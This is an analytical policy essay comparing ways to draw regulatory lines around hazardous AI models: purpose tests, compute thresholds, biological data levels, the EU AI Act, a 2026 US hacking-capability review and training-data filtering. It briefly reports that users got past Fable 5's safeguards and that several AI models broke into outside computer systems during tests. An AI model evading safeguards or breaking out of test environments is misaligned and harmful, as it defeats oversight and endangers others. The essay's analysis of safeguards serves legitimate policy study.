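Kidron wanted Parliament to impose a specific duty instead. Her amendment would have required online services to assess whether people could use them to create child abuse images, and to reduce any risk they found within 14 days. The government argued that this would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty. The Lords also added an offence that the government had not proposed, of providing a chatbot that can make illegal content. The Commons had yet to consider that offence when the Library wrote its briefing. Wiggin lists it as part of the Act, but may be describing the Lords' version.

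In the fifteen weeks between Lloyd's statement and the bill becoming law, the government went from excluding general-purpose tools to supporting an offence that might cover some of them and a power that clearly could. Ministers cited Grok when they defended both changes, but it was not the only reason, since campaigners had wanted broader rules before the scandal. Openness advocates can point out that the narrow boundary widened soon after a general-purpose system caused a scandal. Nonproliferation advocates can reply that a ban limited to specialist tools would have done nothing about it. Parliament decided openly to widen the criminal offence, but ministers can now go further by regulation, which usually receives less scrutiny than a bill.

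A purpose test would transfer poorly to viruses or hacking. It works for child abuse images because almost nobody has a good reason to want a tool that makes them. But vaccine developers want to know which mutations help a virus evade immunity, and an attacker might want the same information. Nearly every developer of a biological model has a legitimate purpose, so the test would restrict almost no models. It would cover someone who retrained a published model to build a weapon, but the prospect of a few years in prison for possessing the software is unlikely to deter a person planning a pandemic.

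A boundary based on purpose has an advantage over a technical threshold because its meaning doesn't change as computers get cheaper. A model adapted to produce abuse images will still fit that description in 2036. But if general-purpose models become good enough that offenders no longer need to adapt them, a rule against adapted models will cover a shrinking share of the problem.

### Computing power and biological data: Executive Order 14110

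In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as the sequences of genomes and proteins. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests, but the order did not prohibit any model.

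The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because a specialist model devotes all its training to one subject. A chatbot's training also covers law, cooking and dozens of languages. But even the lower threshold would have missed some important models, as a rough calculation shows. For many models, the number of calculations in training is approximately

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

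where a token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or one building block of a protein.

ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an API with safety filters, according to Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They report that the smallest version was trained on 771 billion tokens, which would take about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations, or about one-fifteenth of the order's biological threshold. They give the total for this version as 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup>, but that figure fits the largest version much better.

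If so, the order would have covered the large version, whose developer can watch for misuse, but not the small one that anyone can run in private. The large version should be better at difficult tasks, but Qureshi and colleagues say all three have the same core functions.

A small model is not necessarily dangerous. ESM3 did worse on tests involving viruses when researchers left viral proteins out of its training data. But further training, of the kind scientists carried out on Evo, takes little computing power. Training a model of 7 billion parameters on a billion tokens of viral data would take about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Counting the original training as well would help only if that training came close to the threshold.

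A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by mixing in other data. The table assumes that "primarily" means more than half, and that each kind of data's share of the calculations equals its share of the data. All the models in the table except ESM3 are hypothetical.

| Model | Total calculations | Biological share | Calculations on biological data | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
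| Smallest ESM3 | 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Nearly all | About 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | No |
| Specialist genome model | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 100% | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Yes |
| The same model with ordinary text added | 4.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 48% | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | No |
| Large general-purpose model | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10% | 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

The large general-purpose model gets five times as much biological training as the specialist genome model, but its developer doesn't have to report it. The specialist model's developer could avoid reporting by roughly doubling the cost of training. Counting only the calculations on biological data would close this gap, but the rule would then also cover chatbots trained on enough biology, and openness advocates would see that as the expansion they had predicted.

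Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Suppose that better training methods halve the calculations needed for a given ability every year. A model as capable as one that just reached the threshold in October 2023 would need only an eighth as many calculations by October 2026. Meanwhile, as chips got cheaper, more harmless models would exceed the threshold. The order sensibly required the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, but yearly technical adjustments are the kind of change that Volokh expected voters to overlook.

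President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after less than 15 months, so there is little evidence of how the biological threshold would have worked. The threshold's main strength was that a developer could usually tell beforehand whether it applied.

### Controlling the data: Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues would rely on the controls on new biological data mentioned earlier, and would set no threshold for models. The table shows their five Biosecurity Data Levels, with preliminary examples of the data at each.

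| Level | Main kinds of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on downloads |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Users with accredited identities |
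| 3 | Data on what makes viruses that are likely to infect humans more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in trusted research environments, where they send their code to the data and receive only results that have been checked. English researchers already study health records this way through a platform called OpenSAFELY. Training AI models would take far more computing power, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared platform that small laboratories could afford to use.

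Bloomfield and colleagues give several reasons for controlling data. Computing power and AI software are widely available, but new biological measurements take money and laboratory expertise to produce. Early evidence also suggests that training data affects what these models can do. Evo 2, whose developers left out the same kinds of virus as they had for Evo, performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. When some of the researchers who proposed the scheme trained it further on human viruses, it got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at identifying variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity. More than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference on biotechnology endorsed data controls of some kind. Bloomfield and colleagues add that a planned system is probably better than whatever governments might improvise later.

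The scheme avoids much of the argument over specialist and general-purpose models. If a dataset isn't public, neither a university's protein model nor a company's chatbot can learn from it without permission, so an attacker can't get around the control by switching from one kind of model to the other. In the terms of the earlier voting example, the scheme also creates little that a general control could use.

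Bloomfield and colleagues would, however, restrict some models. Scientists who train a model on highly hazardous data inside a secure environment could not take the weights out. An openness advocate might accept this for a few models but worry about the monitoring that comes with it, which could include tracking how users type and, at level 4, facial recognition.

The levels also produce awkward cases. A plant scientist who sequences a new tomato virus would create level 1 data, although the virus can't infect people. Software predictions of viral protein structures would also be level 1, so a student could create restricted data by running a public program on a public sequence. An existing public dataset about a dangerous human virus would stay unrestricted, but a new dataset with much the same information would be at level 3 or 4. This exemption is practical because nobody can withdraw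 data that is already public, but the older data is no less hazardous.

Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak. Scientists would need to share such data quickly, but it would stay public after the outbreak ended.

The scheme covers only part of the biological threat. It would not stop a chatbot from explaining laboratory techniques that it learned from textbooks and published papers. It also has no obvious equivalent for hacking, because models learn about software flaws from ordinary, widely available code and security reports. Even in biology, the authors acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will function. If that approach came to work for the most dangerous traits, the control would probably fail instead of spreading, because so many viral sequences are already public that regulators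 could not rescue it by tightening level 1.

### Generality: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act can leave hazardous specialist models outside its strictest duties for AI models, because those duties apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers of such general-purpose models must assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It does not specify whether many tasks within one science would qualify. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act suggest that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose these abilities because a model that generates language can use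 it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It presumes systemic risk only in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

The largest version of ESM3 exceeds the lower threshold by a factor of about ten, but it works with proteins rather than human language. Qureshi and colleagues therefore conclude that the guidelines exclude it and similar biological models. The Commission's own examples of excluded models include those trained to play chess or to model the weather and other physical systems.

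Some cases are harder to classify. An image generator trained with 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations would probably count as general-purpose, although it can't design a protein. A model trained only to sing song lyrics would not, even though it generates language, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A model trained on both proteins and English, so that users could discuss their designs with it, might count. If a company instead connected an ordinary chatbot to a separate protein model, the chatbot could count while the protein model did not, although users might notice no difference.

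The Act's text gives some support to a broader reading. One of its introductory passages suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, should count as general. Every version of ESM3 is larger than that. Another passage mentions the danger of making weapons easier to develop, and an annex on identifying systemic risk mentions biological sequences. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

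Qureshi and colleagues want the gap closed. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and production. They have not tested these ratings by experiment, and they cite other researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk. The case for covering ESM3 in particular is therefore weaker than the case for covering hazardous biological models in general.

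They propose several remedies, which differ in how openly officials would decide. The Commission could, on its own, interpret "generality" to include a wide range of tasks within one field. That would be quick, but the same interpretation might cover a versatile weather model, and openness advocates could fairly object that the Act's scope had drifted. Alternatively, lawmakers could amend the Act to let officials designate a hazardous specialist model directly. This would take longer, but lawmakers would have to decide openly whether biological models deserve special treatment, and they would not have to treat a protein model as general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its list of dual-use exports, though that would do little about misuse within Europe.

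### Which boundaries follow the hazard

| Boundary | Does the reason stop at the line? | Does it cover enough of the threat? | Can a developer tell beforehand? | Does it keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators made for child abuse images | Yes, because they have almost no lawful use | No, it misses general-purpose models | Usually | Yes |
| Tools supplied for fake intimate images | Mostly | Perhaps, depending on the courts | Not always | Yes, but a product's status can change |
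| 10<sup>23</sup> calculations on mainly biological data | No | It misses small and mixed models | Usually | No |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Mostly, apart from the exemption for old data | Only for new biological data | Only after experts write detailed lists | Only while models need laboratory measurements |
| EU thresholds and language test | No | It covers large chatbots but misses biological specialists | Usually | The numbers go out of date, and mixed models blur the language test |

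The computing thresholds are clear but easily become outdated. They can help a government decide which models to examine first, as long as it doesn't assume that models below the threshold are safe. The EU's language test is also fairly clear, but it is a poor guide to biological danger.

A boundary based on a model's purpose matches the hazard closely for child abuse images but poorly for most dual-use science. For biology, the data levels match the hazard best and put the least pressure on general-purpose AI. If they are worth adopting, they are also the most urgent to adopt. A government can lower a computing threshold in 2030 and apply it to every model trained afterwards, but any dangerous dataset that laboratories have published by then will remain available.

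## Boundaries set by measured capability

Purpose, training data and computing power are indirect signs of danger. A government could instead test what each model can do and restrict any that shows a hazardous ability. A rule for models that can break into a well-defended network without human help would apply equally to a specialist hacking program, a coding assistant and a chatbot.

Such a rule answers much of the nonproliferation objection. An attacker who can't get the hacking program can't just switch to an equally capable chatbot, because the rule covers that too. But the rule can also come to cover nearly every new general-purpose model without any change to its text. The United States tried such a boundary in 2026, and within a month the government had restricted the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

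### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bases its model reviews on a single hazardous ability, hacking. The process has five steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
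2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model to protect critical infrastructure before its wider release.

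Developers take part voluntarily, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. But this limits only what officials may do under that section, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

Trump had scrapped an earlier version in May. That draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final order also emphasizes resilience, directing agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

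The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and provides no new money. It also warns that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials set the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short.

Meanwhile, outsiders were losing one way to judge where a threshold might lie. The administration had reportedly told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

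### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

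The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, for the government's account. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the failure as serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and the export control as a reluctant last resort.

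Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company said it had seen evidence of only a narrow failure, which exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find with their safeguards intact. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's findings.

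Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

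Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. Anthropic measured uplift, and by that measure the failure gave an attacker nothing new if weaker models could do the same things. Officials may have been more worried about the underlying model's abilities, which a worse failure could expose.

A capability rule has to specify whether officials test models with or without their safeguards. If they test without safeguards, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 get the same score, and a developer gains nothing under the rule by adding protection. If they test with safeguards on, a model's status can change as soon as someone finds a way around them. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow failures would essentially stop new releases if the government did it to every company.

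### Is remote use of a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

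Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review essay found the letter's legal basis odd. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted people from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Even if those provisions applied, the department could require a licence only for an export. Three examples show why that is uncertain:

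- **An Anthropic engineer from India works with the model's weights in San Francisco.** This is the easiest case for the government. The weights are the technology itself, and sharing them with a foreign national is what regulators call a "deemed export", under the rule that also complicates safety tests of chatbots.
- **A customer in Lyon gets an answer that would help build a hacking tool.** Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such an answer, because they control information needed to develop restricted items. But that would justify blocking dangerous answers, and would justify blocking the whole model only if the company's filters didn't work.
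- **The same customer asks for a translation of a recipe.** The weights stay on the company's computers and the answer is harmless. The government can restrict this exchange as an export only if access to the model is itself an export.

The letter affected all three people. In the third person's case, the law looks unfavourable to the government. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access alone does not "release" a technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein infers that members thought existing law did not cover it.

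The department could argue that access lets foreign laboratories copy a model by distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but Commerce does not count giving a foreign national that version as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation may not be enough to make access to a model a deemed export.

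The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, but that did not settle what the law allows. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) asks whether a system built to control things can govern capabilities.

Whether access to a hosted model counts as an export matters well beyond cybersecurity. If it does, officials could use the same power against a model with a different hazardous ability, or one they disliked for other reasons, as long as they could connect it to national security. If it does not, they would probably need a new law, and Congress would have to debate the limits in public.

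### From one company's models to a standing review

Two White House offices soon asked OpenAI to restrict its next model too, by releasing GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed.

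On 26 June OpenAI began a preview with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that OpenAI had told the government who they were. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but objected to making such a process the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems.

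GPT-5.6 shows that a capability boundary depends on whose threshold applies. Its most powerful version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. But it did not reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's own safety framework, because in tests on two web browsers it found flaws without turning them into a complete attack by itself. The restricted preview of GPT-5.6 also included two cheaper versions. OpenAI described one of them, Terra, as about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already public, although all three versions had improved at cyber tasks.

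Also on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what had satisfied the department, particularly about foreign nationals, whom it had originally barred.

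Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to future models that advance national-security capabilities, as well as computing power for government tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, a day after news that the administration had approved the release.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, as the order required, and reviewed it with leading companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials exempted open-weight models and defined a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, even the developer's employees would have limited access to the model. The government would therefore influence how a company used its model internally as well as when the company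 could sell it.

In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official defended the decision not to publish, arguing that the government need not broadcast everything unclassified. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

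On 29 September, after several AI models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, Trump announced a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation that leaves room for future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start".

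In December, the companies set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

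The accord moves away from measured capability by applying its commitments to the six companies that signed it, whatever their models score on a hacking test. The controls are also meant partly to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly, which is a different danger from a criminal asking a model for help.

### Is it licensing?

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the voluntary programme would really be an involuntary system of approval. In the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

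Adam Conner reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He conceded that no single step had created a licensing system, but thought the steps together amounted to one because the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. He warned that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or delay one company's release while letting a competitor go ahead. Conner would keep the power to restrict models, but wants Congress to make it temporary and give courts a way to review it.

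Other critics disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI but have similar complaints about this process. Nolan (2026) quotes several in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objects that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

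Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the legal case and considers the government's authority plausible, but he still wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but argued that the June letter was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts.

The administration's main defence is that companies cooperate voluntarily and that section 3(c) rules out licensing. It can also point out that the restrictions were brief and that it consulted the companies on the framework. In June the White House said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

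The best test of that defence would be a leading company declining a government request and releasing its model anyway. The closest example is discouraging. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and the government then used the law to compel it. OpenAI almost certainly knew about this when it received its own request less than two weeks later.

### Four readings of the summer

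Several facts weigh against calling these events very fast scope creep, though an openness advocate could see them that way. On 2 June the government announced voluntary tests of hacking ability, and 24 days later officials were approving which companies could use a general-purpose model. But the order was about general-purpose models from the start, since Mythos had prompted it. Nobody widened its text, and Commerce acted against Anthropic under an older law. The testing period had also been cut, from 90 mandatory days in the May draft to 30 voluntary days in the final order.

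Hacking ability explains which models attracted the government's attention but not how it treated them. Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all unusually good at hacking, and the government restricted each of them, so a nonproliferation advocate could argue that the control rightly followed the ability. But under the letter, an American criminal could still have used Fable 5, while a Canadian working to improve safeguards at Anthropic could not. The government also left GPT-5.5 alone, although Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could match the reported results.

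Others blame a feud between the government and Anthropic. Hostility may explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI a request, but it doesn't explain why both faced restrictions. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar export controls on comparable models. But it restricted OpenAI's model soon afterwards, and talks about that release had begun before Anthropic withdrew its own model. The complaint about Fable 5 also reportedly came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

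A more reassuring reading of the quick reversal is that commercial and political pressure limits how long a government can block a popular product. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview. Rozenshtein thought the government had reason to settle because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Fortune (2026) described the return of Anthropic's models as a reset to the status quo, which was true for customers, but the developers now faced a standing process of government review. A licensing system can also approve every application quickly, so short delays don't show that companies are free to ignore it.

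The readings are partly compatible. Capability best explains which models the government restricted, the feud may explain why it treated Anthropic more harshly, and commercial pressure may explain why the bans were short. The openness camp's reading best describes what remained afterwards, an expectation that officials will see the most capable closed models first. Controlling one ability of a general-purpose model can also take away its other uses. That summer, people who used Fable 5 to draft letters lost access to it because it might help hackers.

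### A secret and relative threshold

In principle, a capability threshold does well on the first of the four tests, whether the reason for control stops applying at the line, because it separates models that can carry out serious cyberattacks from those that can't. The 2026 version is less principled because its reported definition leaves out open models with the same ability. The benchmark is also classified, so outsiders can't check whether the threshold corresponds to a real increase in danger.

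The framework covers much more of the cyber threat than a rule for specialist hacking tools would, because it includes general-purpose models. But developers can decline to take part, and the benchmark does not cover biology. A review shortly before release would also come too late to prevent accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

The third test is whether a developer can tell beforehand which side of the line a model is on. The framework does badly on this test because a developer can ask the government about a model in training but can't read the threshold and plan around it. Companies that officials invite to briefings have an advantage over those they don't. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

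One benefit of secrecy is that a developer can't aim just under a score it doesn't know, the way Nvidia designed chips to fit just under the published limits of 2022. But a secret threshold cannot become the kind of focal point Schelling described. If officials lowered it next year, openness advocates might never find out, and nonproliferation advocates might not find out if officials raised it to please a company.

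The fourth test, whether the line keeps its meaning, depends on whether the threshold is fixed at one level of ability or relative, moving with the best model as "state-of-the-art" does. Suppose that the best model in June 2026 scores 100 on a hacking scale and that scores double every four months, as in the British estimate cited earlier. Suppose also that a middling model always scores one-eighth as much as the best. The fixed threshold is 100, and the relative threshold is half the best score.

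| Date | Best model | Middling model | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 100 | 12.5 | 100 | 50 |
| October 2026 | 200 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| February 2027 | 400 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| June 2027 | 800 | 100 | 100 | 400 |

Within a year, the fixed threshold covers middling models, as openness advocates fear. The relative threshold never covers them, but by June 2027 it lets a developer release without any review a model almost four times as capable as the one that caused the original alarm.

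The reported August definition covers only models that are both state-of-the-art and a national security risk. If officials apply it literally, the framework should keep covering only a few leading models, so it is less likely to spread to ordinary chatbots than the events of June might suggest. However, officials could stretch "state-of-the-art" to include any recent model, and the public would have no text to cite against them.

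A relative threshold makes sense if the government only wants to buy time. While a new model is restricted, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws, so a model of the same strength will find fewer to exploit a year later. This reasoning is much weaker for biology. If a model can design a dangerous virus, its designs do not become safer when a better model comes out, and vaccines and other defences may take years to develop. A government that added biological abilities to the benchmark would therefore have good reason to use a fixed threshold for them, and would have to accept that more and more general-purpose models would cross it.

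## Boundaries set inside a general-purpose model

A developer can also keep a general-purpose model available to everyone and restrict a single hazardous ability inside it. The developer can remove the ability by keeping certain material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the skill well. Or it can gate the ability by training the full model but letting only vetted users reach that part. Either control seems to offer each camp what it most wants. People who want help with letters or spreadsheets should lose little, unlike the Fable 5 users who lost the whole model in June 2026. An attacker who can't get a specialist tool can't simply turn to the chatbot, because the restriction applies there too.

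### Filtering the training data

A language model learns about viruses from its training data. To filter that data, a developer finds the hazardous documents and discards them before training starts. The data contains hundreds of millions of documents, so people can't read them all, and the vocabulary of a dangerous paper also appears in textbooks and news reports about flu.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could work anyway. They came mainly from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their filter had two stages:

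1. A simple program compared every document with a list of terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had picked out of papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of documents passed and went straight into the training data.
2. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and judged whether each dealt with hazardous topics or with ordinary biology.

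The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one with unfiltered data and the others with filtered data. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, between 8% and 10% of the total.

To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of dual-use biology as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They did not get noticeably worse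 at unrelated subjects.

Developers more often try to suppress a hazardous ability after a model has learned it than filter the training data to keep the model from learning it. Other people can usually undo this suppression quickly. Models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore the ability, more than ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards. Further training can still restore removed abilities in open-weight models, so removal delays misuse but does not rule it out.

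The experiment has other limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The models were small, had not been trained as chatbots, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The test covered facts, not the ability to do laboratory work. A filtered model could also use hazardous information supplied by a user or a search tool, although a person who can find the information that way may not need the model. The team also took an existing test as their target instead of trying to settle which knowledge is hazardous, which would be harder for a legislature to do.

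O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Lee and colleagues had removed abilities in a similar way from models with up to 500 million parameters, but other researchers who filtered out toxic language got mixed results, and some of their models became easier to manipulate. Hacking relies partly on precise knowledge, such as the details of a particular software flaw, but finding a new flaw depends largely on understanding code, which a coding assistant has to do anyway.

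### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried removal on a model about 400 times as large. According to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, much further. As training continued, the model got steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

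Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removed material. The task was to turn recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, into working attacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, while K3 had solved 33.3%. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, measured a similar 32% for K3 on a different set of tasks.

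Supporters and critics of removal can both cite these figures. The last two rows of the table are hypothetical. They assume that each system is as hard to break into as a typical test task, and that success against one doesn't affect the chance of success against another.

| Measure | Without removal | As released | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 90.5% | 81% | 33.3% |
| Tasks failed | 9.5% | 19% | 66.7% |
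| Chance of breaking into five systems in a row | 61% | 35% | 0.4% |
| Chance of breaking into at least one of two systems | 99% | 96% | 56% |

Supporters can say that removal doubled the number of failures. If an attack has five stages and all must succeed, removal cuts its chance of success from 61% to 35%. Supporters can also point to DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which by Moonshot's count solved 85.7% of the tasks. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without removal but fell below it with removal. Someone who could already download V4.1-Flash therefore got little or no uplift from K3.1 Pro, unless the two models succeed at different tasks.

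A critic can reply that removal took away only a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3, which was 47.7 points with removal and would have been 57.2 without it. A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob needs only one success, so the difference between 99% and 96% hardly matters to them.

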